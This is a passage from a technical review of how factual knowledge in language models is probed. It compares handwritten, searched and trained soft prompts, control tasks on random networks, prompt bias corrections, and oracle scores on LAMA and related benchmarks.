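| Position held | "x has the position of ___" | 8.0% | "x explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___" | 27.2% |

The last word of each prompt makes more sense than the rest. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in machine-made prompts for six language models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that the words just before the answer matter most.

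A sensible last word can also suggest one particular answer. For example, "acid" suggests "jazz" because acid jazz is a genre. Zhong and colleagues found that prompts ending in "acid", "defensive" and "consecrated" made BERT answer "jazz", "midfielder" and "bishop", respectively, for more than 95% of subjects. The filter had kept "bishop" out of the prompt but allowed "consecrated", which is strongly associated with it. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) used AutoPrompt on OPT-1.3b and found a prompt for continents, "x Antarctica = sequelsStationrough ___", that contained an answer and beat reasonable handwritten prompts.

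Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT holds more facts than earlier estimates suggested. They treated a prompt's score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, partly because a prompt adds few trainable parts. They also acknowledged that their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. One result supports this concern. AutoPrompt gained 12.2 points over the default prompts on LAMA, but 19.2 on test facts from the same collection as the training facts. Better recall alone does not explain this difference, although the default prompts may also have suited the second set less well.

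### OptiPrompt's trained vectors

BERT's embeddings for real tokens are only some of the lists of 768 numbers that the network can take as input. Zhong and colleagues dropped the restriction to real tokens and trained the numbers directly, a method they named OptiPrompt. The basic form of the prompt is

x v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ v₅ ___

where each v is a vector of 768 trainable numbers. Five vectors contain 3,840 numbers, compared with BERT-base's 110 million parameters, which stay fixed throughout. A prompt of this kind is usually known as a soft prompt.

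Zhong and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each relation on Shin and colleagues' data, with 800 facts for training and 200 for development. Training minimises the loss

Loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | x₁, v) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, v)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the subjects of the training facts, y₁ to yₙ are their correct answers, and P is the probability that BERT gives the answer in the blank. The loss falls as the correct answers become more probable. After each small batch of facts, gradient descent adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the loss. Training passes through the facts ten times.

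The vectors can start as random numbers or as the embeddings of a handwritten prompt. For citizenship, "x is ___ citizen" becomes "x v₁ ___ v₂", with v₁ starting as "is" and v₂ as "citizen". The choice makes little difference to the score. Five random vectors reached 47.6%, ten reached 48.1%, and vectors that started from the handwritten prompts reached 48.6%.

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, found much the same with weighted mixtures of soft prompts. BERT-base scored 50.7% when the vectors started from mined prompts and 48.1% when they started from random numbers. They inferred that language models know more than previously thought and that this knowledge is easy to elicit. But if the original words contribute so little, most of the prompt's effect must come from the training facts, and training on them could fit the prompt to the answers as well as to the question.

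The gains differ greatly between types of relation:

| Prompt | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (handwritten) | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompt | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% |

Handwritten prompts still score best on the one-to-one relations, "capital of" and its inverse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for these relations and that training has difficulty finding them. It probably also matters that knowing some capitals doesn't help in guessing others, since each is the capital of only one country. Training the prompt therefore lowered the score where the training facts didn't help with guessing, but this is only suggestive, because it rests on two relations and "The capital of x is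 ___" is already about as clear as a prompt can be.

### Models that cannot know the facts

No test fact appears in the training data, so a trained prompt can't have memorised the test answers, but it may have learned which answers are likely. Zhong and colleagues first checked whether the training facts contain this information, using two simple statistical models that involve no language model.

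The class-prior model is the rule of always giving a relation's most common training answer, which scores 17.3%. The other model, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. It counts how often each word goes with each answer in the training facts and combines these counts as if the words were independent:

score(y) = P(y) × P(y | w₁) × … × P(y | wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words in the name and y is a candidate answer. This model scores 24.6%, only 6.5 points below BERT-base with the default prompts.

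The extra points come from words in the subject's name that predict the answer, as two relations show. For "member of", the score rises from 2.2% to 59.6%. The training facts link the word "football" with FIFA, so the classifier can answer correctly for the Ghana Football Association without any other information about it. For manufacturers, the score rises from 8.9% to 62.0%, because "Chevrolet" in the name Chevrolet Impala identifies the maker.

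These results show that a prompt could learn to predict test facts from the training facts, but not that it does. OptiPrompt raises the score on manufacturers only from 85.5% to 87.3% and lowers the score on "member of" from 67.1% to 64.0%. It helps so little because BERT can already use many of these names with the default prompts.

To test the prompts themselves, Zhong and colleagues trained them on networks that couldn't know the facts. In the random-embeddings control, they replaced BERT's embeddings with random numbers and kept the other layers. Each token still has its own numbers, so a prompt can learn that "football" goes with FIFA. The control removes what BERT had learned about particular words. In the random-model control, every parameter in the network is random, which also removes anything the other layers had learned about handling text. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues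 also trained all the parameters of both networks on the same facts. The averages over the 41 relations are:

| Network | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Training the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 4.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% |
| Fully random | 0.0% | 16.6% | 21.0% |

With OptiPrompt, a network that has not been pretrained answers about one in six LAMA questions correctly. Nearly all of its correct answers are the most common answer for the relation. An exception is the relation for languages a person speaks, where it answers "English" for some people and "French" for others and gets 25.3% right.

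Random embeddings allow some more elaborate strategies than a fully random network does. For the jurisdiction of a law or office, OptiPrompt scores 42.8% with random embeddings and 9.6% with the fully random network. Many answers in this relation are part of the subject's name, as in "Governor of Tasmania". BERT's remaining layers can probably still copy a word from the name into the blank without any information about its meaning.

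AutoPrompt's prompts may still contain such information, even though they score 0.0% on the random network. The search is harder on a random network, and on the real BERT it found prompts that produce the most common answer. For example, AutoPrompt raised BERT's score for the position a player has on a team from 0.5% to 41.7%, which Shin and colleagues presented as a case where the default prompt was too vague. OptiPrompt also scores 41.7% on the random network, by answering "midfielder" for everyone.

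The scores in the table probably also understate what a prompt can learn. When Zhong and colleagues trained the whole random network, it got 70.2% of manufacturers right, but a prompt for the same network got only 8.9%. The training facts contained information that the prompt couldn't use in the random network. A prompt can probably use more of it in the real BERT, which is much more capable.

### Where the lower-bound argument fails

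A trained prompt's score can be read as a lower bound only if the training facts hold no information about the test answers. The argument for this reading is flawed because training facts can help predict the test answers even when the two sets share no facts. For example, if 60% of people in a dataset have French as their native language, French is a good guess for the next person in it.

A random network stores no facts, so K and M are both 0 in the earlier equation C = K − M + L, and all of its correct answers belong to L, the correct answers that don't come from stored facts. Training the prompt can raise the score by reducing M (the stored facts that the model fails to produce), increasing L, or both.

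As with the earlier baseline, subtracting the random network's 16.6% from OptiPrompt's 48.6% would also remove facts that BERT has stored. For native languages, the random network scores 60.1% by always answering French, while BERT scores 72.2% with a default prompt that used no training facts. BERT has presumably stored the native language of some of the French speakers the random network gets right. The subtraction could also leave in some lucky guesses, because the real BERT may guess more facts correctly than the random network does.

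The control is more useful for comparing models. On a set of facts that suits several models' vocabularies, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with BERT-base and 52.7% with BERT-large, while their random versions scored 19.9% and 19.3%. So the larger network was no better at using the training facts in this test. Zhong and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT-large does store 1% or 2% more of the facts.

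### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also divided the test facts by whether a model without BERT's knowledge could get them right. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models answered it correctly: the Naive Bayes classifier, the fully trained network that started with random embeddings, or the fully trained network that started with all parameters random. They called the other facts hard.

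| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompt | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt scores 34.1 points higher than the default prompts on easy facts and 8.7 points higher on hard ones. AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. For facts about the position a person plays, it gets all 397 easy ones right and none of the 555 hard ones.

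These percentages give each relation equal weight, even though "capital of" has only one easy fact and the manufacturer relation has 791. Weighted by number of facts, Zhong and colleagues' results show that BERT gets about 6,200 more facts right with OptiPrompt than with the default prompts, roughly 4,200 of them easy and 2,000 hard. About two thirds of the improvement is therefore on facts that a model without BERT's knowledge could also get right.

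This is good evidence that learned regularities could account for most of the gain from training, and that AutoPrompt in particular revealed few additional facts. The gain on hard facts is some evidence of better recall. But the split doesn't separate the two causes cleanly, because a fact can be both easy to guess and stored. BERT answers 41.5% of the easy facts with default prompts, which were written without using the training facts. The extra easy facts that OptiPrompt gets right may include some that BERT had stored but that a vague default prompt failed to elicit.

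A correct answer on a hard fact can still be a guess because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the three models that define the split don't cover every way of predicting an answer. One of their hard examples is that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. Jiang and colleagues' prompt gives London, AutoPrompt gives Copenhagen and OptiPrompt gives Oslo. BERT may have stored something about Hagerup, or it may have associated his name with Norway and predicted the largest Norwegian city. A trained BERT could make that guess, whereas the Naive Bayes classifier could do so only if its training facts contained a similar name.

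Part of the gain on hard facts also comes from making the question clearer. Religion, continent and citizenship account for nearly two fifths of the average gain, and the default prompts do very badly on all three. For continents, the default is "x is located in ___", and for Snowdon BERT answers "Wales", which is true but is not a continent. OptiPrompt raises the score on hard continent facts from 3.0% to 50.7%. As with solved examples, some of the new correct answers may be guesses that became easier once the type of answer was clear. The continent training facts also influence the predictions. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of these facts, and both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt give it as the answer for Snowdon.

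A handwritten prompt can achieve some of this gain without training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, tried several prompts for the country a place is in. "x is located in ___" scored 31.3%, while "x is located in which country? In ___" scored 51.1%. The second score is about the same as AutoPrompt's (51.0%) and not far below OptiPrompt's (57.8%).

A trained prompt can also miss facts that the default prompt retrieved. For "member of", OptiPrompt raises the score on the 139 easy facts from 87.1% to 95.0% (11 more correct answers), but lowers it on the 86 hard facts from 34.9% to 14.0% (18 fewer). A higher average score can hide worse recall on some of the facts that are most informative about what the model has stored.

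Qin and Eisner ran a different check on their soft prompts, dividing the facts so that no answer appeared in both the training and test sets. Learning the common answers therefore couldn't help. On BERT-base, the soft prompts scored 23.0% and Jiang and colleagues' mined prompts scored 18.9%, a gain of 4.1 points. With the ordinary division, the gain had been between 14.7 and 16.6 points, depending on how much of the network's input they tuned. On BERT-large, the gain was 3.2 points, compared with about 12 with the ordinary division.

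Qin and Eisner presented this result as evidence that soft prompts generalise to new answers, and it does support that claim. It also suggests that most of the ordinary gain depends on answers that the training and test sets share. The 4.1-point gain may understate the improvement in recall, because training has raised the probability of answers that are all wrong for the test facts. It may also overstate the improvement, because training can still fit the prompt to the type of answer, such as a city or a language, which makes guesses more accurate.

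### Control tasks for linguistic probes

The idea of testing a prompt on a model without the relevant knowledge comes from research on grammar. A linguistic probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers for a word and predicts a property such as its part of speech. High accuracy could mean that the network represents parts of speech, or that the classifier learned them from its training examples.

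In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise. They replaced each word's part of speech with a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might get tag 10 and "ran" tag 15. No network could have learned these tags from text, so the probe can do well only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

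They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear classifier reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex classifier with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex classifier can memorise almost any set of tags, so its high score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

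Zhong and colleagues adapted the idea by randomising the network and keeping the real answers. They wanted to detect links between names and answers in the training facts, and random answers would have destroyed those links.

Later work questions how much such controls can show. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a trained prompt, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a random task comes from the probe alone. If the language model helps the prompt memorise the tags, the control score depends on both the model and the prompt.

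A similar doubt applies to the random-model control for facts, because a network with random weights can still do useful computation. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), random transformers (the type of network that BERT uses) performed a range of tasks when only their input and output embeddings were trained. Some produced grammatical but largely nonsensical text. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a prompt can make a random transformer with one attention layer compute a kernel estimator, a standard method that predicts a new value from a weighted average of known examples, with more weight on similar ones. OptiPrompt uses only five or ten vectors, far fewer than the theorem requires. Still, these results make it less surprising that a prompt can carry information from the training facts through a network that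 has stored no facts.

Researchers still use control tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Trained prompts on larger models

Liu and colleagues trained soft prompts for much larger models, using a small additional network to generate the prompt vectors. On about 29,000 LAMA facts, scores rose from 22.8% to 54.4% for GPT2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) and from 23.1% to 64.2% for MegatronLM (11 billion). Liu and colleagues considered this strong evidence that language models hold far more knowledge than people had believed.

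"GPT Understands, Too" compares its tuned prompts with handwritten prompts and with training the model itself, neither of which shows how much an untrained network could score. Zhong and colleagues ran OptiPrompt on randomly initialized versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three masked models with up to 330 million parameters, and all scored between 16.9% and 19.9%. How much a prompt can score by predicting common answers depends mainly on the dataset, so it probably doesn't grow much with model size. MegatronLM's 64.2% therefore probably includes many stored facts. But the 41-point gain may not all be recovered knowledge, because the handwritten prompts put left-to-right models at a disadvantage by placing useful words after the blank, and a larger model may also be better at guessing from names.

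Two years later, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, concluded that it was still unclear whether better scores come from prompts that leak new knowledge into the model. Trained vectors can carry a lot of information. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a few trained vectors could make Llama 2 and Llama 3 models produce text the models had never learned, including long random strings. The researchers trained the vectors on the exact text they wanted, whereas OptiPrompt never has access to the test answers. Their result is a reason for caution about OptiPrompt's scores, but it doesn't directly estimate how much those scores overstate knowledge.

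Another approach is to ask how much a prompt had to learn. If a model has already stored the facts, a small amount of training should be enough to bring them out. *An Empirical Study on Few-shot Knowledge Probing for Pretrained Language Models* (2021) found that 10 or 20 known facts already raise LAMA scores considerably. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a formal measure of what training adds. They sum the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

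EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the training examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The difference, in bits, is the information from the training examples that also helps with new cases. With random labels it is close to zero, because memorising them does not help with the next example. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can be enough to reach much of its best performance.

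For factual prompts, a small number of bits is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because learning common answers also takes few bits. Identifying one word among LAMA's 21,000 candidates takes less than 15 bits. A prompt that learned only the most common answer for each relation, and always produced it, would score 17.3% without recalling any facts.

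## Prompts that favour a dataset's common answers

Even an untrained prompt can favour certain answers, a tendency researchers call prompt bias. For example, the words "was born in" make BERT assign higher probabilities to some cities than others, even without a person's name. If those cities are also common answers in the test, the prompt scores higher, even though the model may not have stored the facts being tested. Otherwise, the prompt can lower the rank of an answer the model has stored.

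*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao and colleagues) measures how much a prompt favours certain answers by hiding the subject as well as the answer. BERT then receives "___ was born in ___", and its probabilities for the second blank are the prompt-only distribution. Some prompts favour one answer very strongly. When *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) hid the subject in LAMA's default prompt for religion, "x is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%.

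### Similar predictions for different facts

If a model answers from stored facts, its predictions should change when the correct answers do. Cao and colleagues tested this with a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer within a relation equally frequent. They sampled facts from Wikidata, up to 50,000 per relation, and counted how often each answer occurred. They then dropped the answers that occurred less often than the median and cut the others down to the median count. This left about 70,000 facts. The results for BERT-large with the default prompts are averages over the relations:

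| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Predictions covered by BERT's five most frequent words | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| P@1 | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The correct answers are far more varied in WIKI-UNI, but BERT-large's predictions are almost as concentrated as before. On average, five words make up 52.2% of its predictions for a relation, but those five words can be correct for at most 7.8% of the facts. So at least 44% of its predictions are wrong answers drawn from these few words.

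Cao and colleagues also compared the distribution of BERT's predictions over the possible answers in the two datasets. The correlation was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were handwritten, mined or made by AutoPrompt. They then compared the prompt-only distribution with the predictions for complete prompts on WIKI-UNI, and the correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They concluded that the prompt dominates the prediction. That conclusion is rather strong, because a correlation of 0.6 means that the prompt-only distribution accounts for about 36% of the variation in the full predictions. The subject still has a considerable effect, partly because it can show what type of answer fits.

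The fall from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI doesn't measure how much of the LAMA score was guesswork, because the two datasets contain different facts. Every LAMA fact matches a passage in Wikipedia, which BERT trained on, but WIKI-UNI draws on Wikidata as a whole, so some of its facts may not be in BERT's training data. The macro-average, which weights LAMA's answers equally, allows a rough comparison. It is 6.6 points below BERT-large's ordinary LAMA score, which suggests that equalising the answers explains about half of the 14-point fall and that WIKI-UNI's facts are also harder.

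### How closely a prompt fits the answers

Prompt bias might also explain why some prompts score higher than others. Cao and colleagues checked whether the best prompts were simply those whose own preferences matched LAMA's answers. They measured the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. If A(y) is the share of facts with the answer y, and Q(y) is the prompt-only probability of y, it can be written as

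KL = A(y₁) log[A(y₁)/Q(y₁)] + A(y₂) log[A(y₂)/Q(y₂)] + …

The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the prompt gives a very low probability to answers that are common in the test. Suppose 80% of the answers in a relation are French and 20% are Dutch. A prompt that gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0, while one that gives them 10% and 90% has a divergence of about 1.4.

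On LAMA, the average divergence was 12.27 for handwritten prompts, 10.40 for mined ones and 10.27 for AutoPrompt. BERT-large's P@1 rose in the same order, from 30.4% to 39.5% and 40.4%. Some of the individual prompts that improved most have little to do with the relation they are supposed to express:

| Relation | Prompt | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | "x used to work in y" | 11.01% | 19.07 |
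| Work location | "x was born in y" | 40.25% | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | "x is y citizen" | 0.00% | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | "x returned to y" | 43.58% | 6.32 |
| Instance of | "x is a y" | 30.15% | 22.98 |
| Instance of | "x is a small y" | 52.60% | 13.98 |

When "x was born in y" is used to test where a person worked, BERT can give the correct city without having stored that fact. It may have recalled a birthplace where the person also worked, or it may link the person with the city more loosely. It may also have produced a large city that the prompt makes likely for any person. The answer also does not meet LAMA's own definition of knowing the fact, because the prompt expresses a different fact.

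Cao and colleagues concluded that "better" prompts fit the dataset's answers better but do not retrieve more knowledge. The divergence can't fully support this conclusion, because it depends both on whether a prompt calls for the right type of answer and on which answers of that type it makes more likely. For example, "x used to work in" can be followed by "advertising" or "television" as naturally as by a city. Cities therefore get low probabilities, and the divergence is high whichever cities the prompt makes more likely.

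Their experiment with solved examples helps to separate these two properties. Adding ten solved examples to "x used to work in y", which already stated the right relation, raised its score by 26.1 points, to about 37%, and the share of predictions that were cities by 71 points. For citizenship, the default prompt with examples scores almost the same as "x returned to y". These two odd prompts therefore probably get most of their advantage from making the type of answer clear. Some of the answers they correct may still be guesses, but the prompts also fix a real fault in the defaults.

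### Guessing from names

Hiding the subject reveals only the preferences that come from the prompt. A model can also guess from the subject's name, and these guesses vary from person to person and look more like recall. Names carry information about where people come from, although *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) describes "Lee" as common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

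*E-BERT* shows that BERT-base gives French as the native language of Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis, all of them French-speaking actors.

Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of LAMA, called LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), by removing facts that are easy to guess from a name. Their first filter deletes a fact if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter applies to people. It puts each part of a person's name into a separate prompt, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and deletes the fact if the correct answer is among BERT's top three predictions. This removes 58% of the facts about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

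On LAMA's T-REx and Google-RE facts together, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The deleted facts were probably easier mainly because BERT could read the subjects' names. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a single vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, BERT had information about the subject without seeing how the name was spelled, and filtering lowered its score only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

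On this benchmark, Jiang and colleagues' weighted prompts still gained 8.1 points for BERT-base, almost as much as the 8.5 points on the full LAMA. This suggests that bias does not explain the whole elicitation gap. The result is less informative about common answers, because the filters leave LAMA's answers nearly as unbalanced as before.

### Subtracting the prompt's preferences

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of common answers more directly. They measured what each prompt would score if the model always gave the top answer in the prompt-only distribution. They also tried to remove the prompt's preferences from the model's predictions. Their ranking, unlike the original LAMA test's, included only candidates of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. This restriction raises BERT-base's score with the default prompts from about 31% to 37.1%.

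Their method runs BERT twice on each fact, once with the complete prompt and once with the subject hidden. Each run produces a vector for the answer's position, just before BERT turns it into scores for individual words. The method subtracts the second vector from the first and scores each candidate with the difference:

score(y) = e(y) · [v(x) − v(___)]

Here e(y) is the output vector for the candidate y, v(x) comes from the complete prompt and v(___) from the prompt with a hidden subject. Since the last step is a dot product, this is nearly the same as ranking the candidates by the ratio

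P(y | subject and prompt) / P(y | prompt alone)

The method therefore picks the answer whose probability in BERT rises most when the subject is added to the prompt. Suppose that the prompt alone gives "Christian" 90% and "Muslim" 5%, and that adding the subject changes these to 60% and 35%. The method chooses "Muslim" because its probability has risen sevenfold while that of "Christian" has fallen by a third, even though "Christian" is still more likely. Xu and colleagues report a real correction of this kind for the religion of Albanians.

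In the DirectX example, BERT named Intel as the developer instead of Microsoft. With the same wording, "is developed by", BERT-base also named Intel for Apple's iChat and Adobe's Digital Negative format, and subtraction produced the right company in both cases. The wording probably hid the right answer for DirectX too, by favouring Intel whatever the product.

The results for BERT-base are:

| Prompts | LAMA: favoured answer alone | LAMA: before | LAMA: after | WIKI-UNI: before | WIKI-UNI: after |
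|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 6.4% | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Always giving the favoured answer scores only about 5% with the default prompts, which strongly favour certain answers but seldom the one most common in LAMA. The score is three times as high for OptiPrompt, which fits the earlier finding that prompts trained on known facts come to favour the common answers among them. It is no lower on LAMA-UHN, at 17.6%, so removing helpful names does not prevent this kind of guessing. With Jiang and colleagues' prompts, however, the favoured answer scores just one point higher than with the defaults on both datasets. Common answers are therefore less likely to explain the whole 8-point gain from weighted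 prompts on LAMA-UHN, although the weighting itself could add some bias.

Subtraction reduces OptiPrompt's lead over the default prompts on LAMA from 12.6 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that complex prompts score higher mainly because they fit the dataset. The result is less clear-cut for BERT-large, where OptiPrompt leads by 13.7 points before the subtraction and 6.4 points after it (38.6% against 32.2%).

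Like subtracting a baseline score, the method probably also removes some facts that the model has stored, because it can rank another answer above a favoured one that the model recalled. Xu and colleagues argue that the lost answers were guesses, because the prompt favoured up to about 90% of them. But the method lowers the scores of favoured answers, so the lost answers would mostly be favoured ones even if BERT had recalled them all.

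They then deleted from LAMA all facts whose answers were among the prompt's favourites. With the 32 most favoured answers gone, subtraction raised the score for Jiang and colleagues' prompts by 10.8 points instead of lowering it. The gain shows how often a favoured word can displace a correct one, but it is not evidence that subtraction improves recall in general, because the deletion removed every case in which lowering a favourite could do harm.

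The gains on WIKI-UNI, where guessing common answers scores almost nothing, are better evidence that default prompts understate what BERT can predict. Subtraction adds 4.2 points there for BERT-base and 3.5 for BERT-large. Prompt bias can therefore increase both the number of stored facts that the model fails to produce (M) and the number of correct answers that don't come from stored facts (L). Some of the 4.2 points may not be recovered facts, because subtraction gives more influence to the subject, including any hints in its name.

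### Prompt bias in later models

Larger models depend less on these preferences but still have them. Xu and colleagues repeated the subtraction with Llama2-7B, using "N/A" in place of the hidden subject. With the default prompts, the subtraction lowered its score from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA and raised it from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI. Llama2 still did far better on LAMA after the correction, which again suggests that scores on WIKI-UNI are low partly because its facts are harder, not only because of bias.

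Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) designed the BEAR probe to avoid several of these problems. They point out that seven of WIKI-UNI's 41 relations contain more than half of its facts. BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations of similar size, with equally frequent answers and no subjects whose names contain the answer, and it favours well-known subjects. The model scores a complete statement for each possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the most probable statement is taken as its choice.

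Random guessing scores 4.7% on BEAR, while BERT-base scores 18.4%, Mistral-7B 65.4% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. Each model's score is an average over three wordings, and the reported variation was about one point for most models. A prompt can still favour certain answers in this test, but this raises the score very little. The newer models' high scores are therefore strong evidence that they have stored many of the facts, although the names may still contain less obvious hints.

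These averages don't show which correct answers are suspect. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined individual facts in CounterFact, a dataset used to study where models store facts. GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 of them correctly. They replaced each subject with "He", "She" or a similar general word and checked whether the model's original answer was still among its top ten. They also asked the model where people's names were common.

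By these tests, 510 of the 1,209 correct answers may depend on shortcuts: 335 on prompt bias, 155 on names and 20 on both. This is a high estimate, because an answer can be among the top ten for "He" and also be a stored fact. About two thirds of the 510 concern subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, and the model is more likely to have memorised facts about such subjects. In some cases, though, the subject clearly contributes little. When Saynova and colleagues disrupted the model's representation of the subject, the original answer became more likely for 22 facts, 18 of which had shown signs of prompt bias.

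Work from 2025 and 2026 finds related effects in newer models, mostly with different tests. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and McCoy, 2025) studied tasks such as counting and forming acronyms, where the input fully determines the answer. Models still favoured outputs that were common in general, and telling them not to rely on prior knowledge greatly improved their results. For multiple-choice questions, *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Balepur and colleagues that language models generally beat chance when given only the options. This resembles the prompt-only test, but with the question hidden instead of the subject.

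The effect of a name seems to depend on the rest of the prompt. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced English names in English prompts with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones. Accuracy typically changed by about one point or less for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The surrounding text in these prompts pointed to the fact, so the models had less need to guess from the name than BERT did with Daniel Ceccaldi.

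Invented subjects give a cleaner test because a model cannot have stored facts about them. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. The right response was to decline, but the models often gave a plausible answer, as when one placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States.

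Models answered instead of declining more often for some relations than for others. Lu and colleagues measured how well a single linear formula could turn a model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. The better the formula worked for a relation, the more often the model answered, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They suggest that when the formula works well, a model can easily produce a plausible answer without a stored fact, but acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this from a preference for common answers. Their test counts any answer as an error, whereas an ordinary benchmark would count "United States" as correct whenever a real building the model didn't know happened to be there.

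## Crediting the best prompt for each fact

When a tester uses one prompt for a whole relation, bias toward one answer lowers the score, because a prompt that always produces "French" is wrong for everyone whose correct answer is different. An oracle score removes this penalty because it credits a fact if any prompt in a set succeeds, whatever the others produce.

Suppose a relation has N test facts and the tester has T prompts. Let S₁ be the set of facts that the model answers correctly with the first prompt, S₂ the set for the second, and so on. The oracle score is

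Oracle = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_T| / N

The symbol ∪ joins the sets, and the vertical bars count the facts in the result. With five facts and three prompts, for example, the model might answer correctly on facts 1, 2 and 3 with the first prompt, facts 1 and 4 with the second, and only fact 5 with the third. The prompts score 40% on average and the best one scores 60%, but the oracle score is 100%. Adding a prompt, even a bad one, can never lower the oracle score.

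Jiang and colleagues calculated oracle scores for their pools of about 40 prompts per relation. The highest came from the mined prompts combined with the defaults:

| | Default prompt | Weighted prompts | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, micro-average | 31.1% | 39.6% | 52.6% |
| BERT-large, micro-average | 32.3% | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| BERT-base, macro-average | 22.8% | 26.6% | 38.0% |
| BERT-large, macro-average | 25.7% | 30.7% | 42.2% |

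A user could obtain the weighted score without knowing the test answers. For BERT-base, weighting the prompts closes 8.5 points of the 21.5-point gap between the default and oracle scores, or 40%. For BERT-large, it closes about half. Jiang and colleagues interpreted the remaining gap as room for better ways of combining prompts. Better combining could help if something in the question other than the answer indicates which prompt to trust, but not for facts where one prompt happened to produce the right word.

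The macro-averaged oracle scores are much lower than the micro-averaged ones, but the gain from weighted prompts to the oracle is nearly as large (11.4 points against 13.0 for BERT-base). The gain therefore doesn't come mainly from common answers, which is evidence against the simplest kind of guessing, where every prompt produces the same common word. However, a set of prompts that favour different words can also guess some of the rarer answers correctly.

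### Choosing a template for a relation or for a fact

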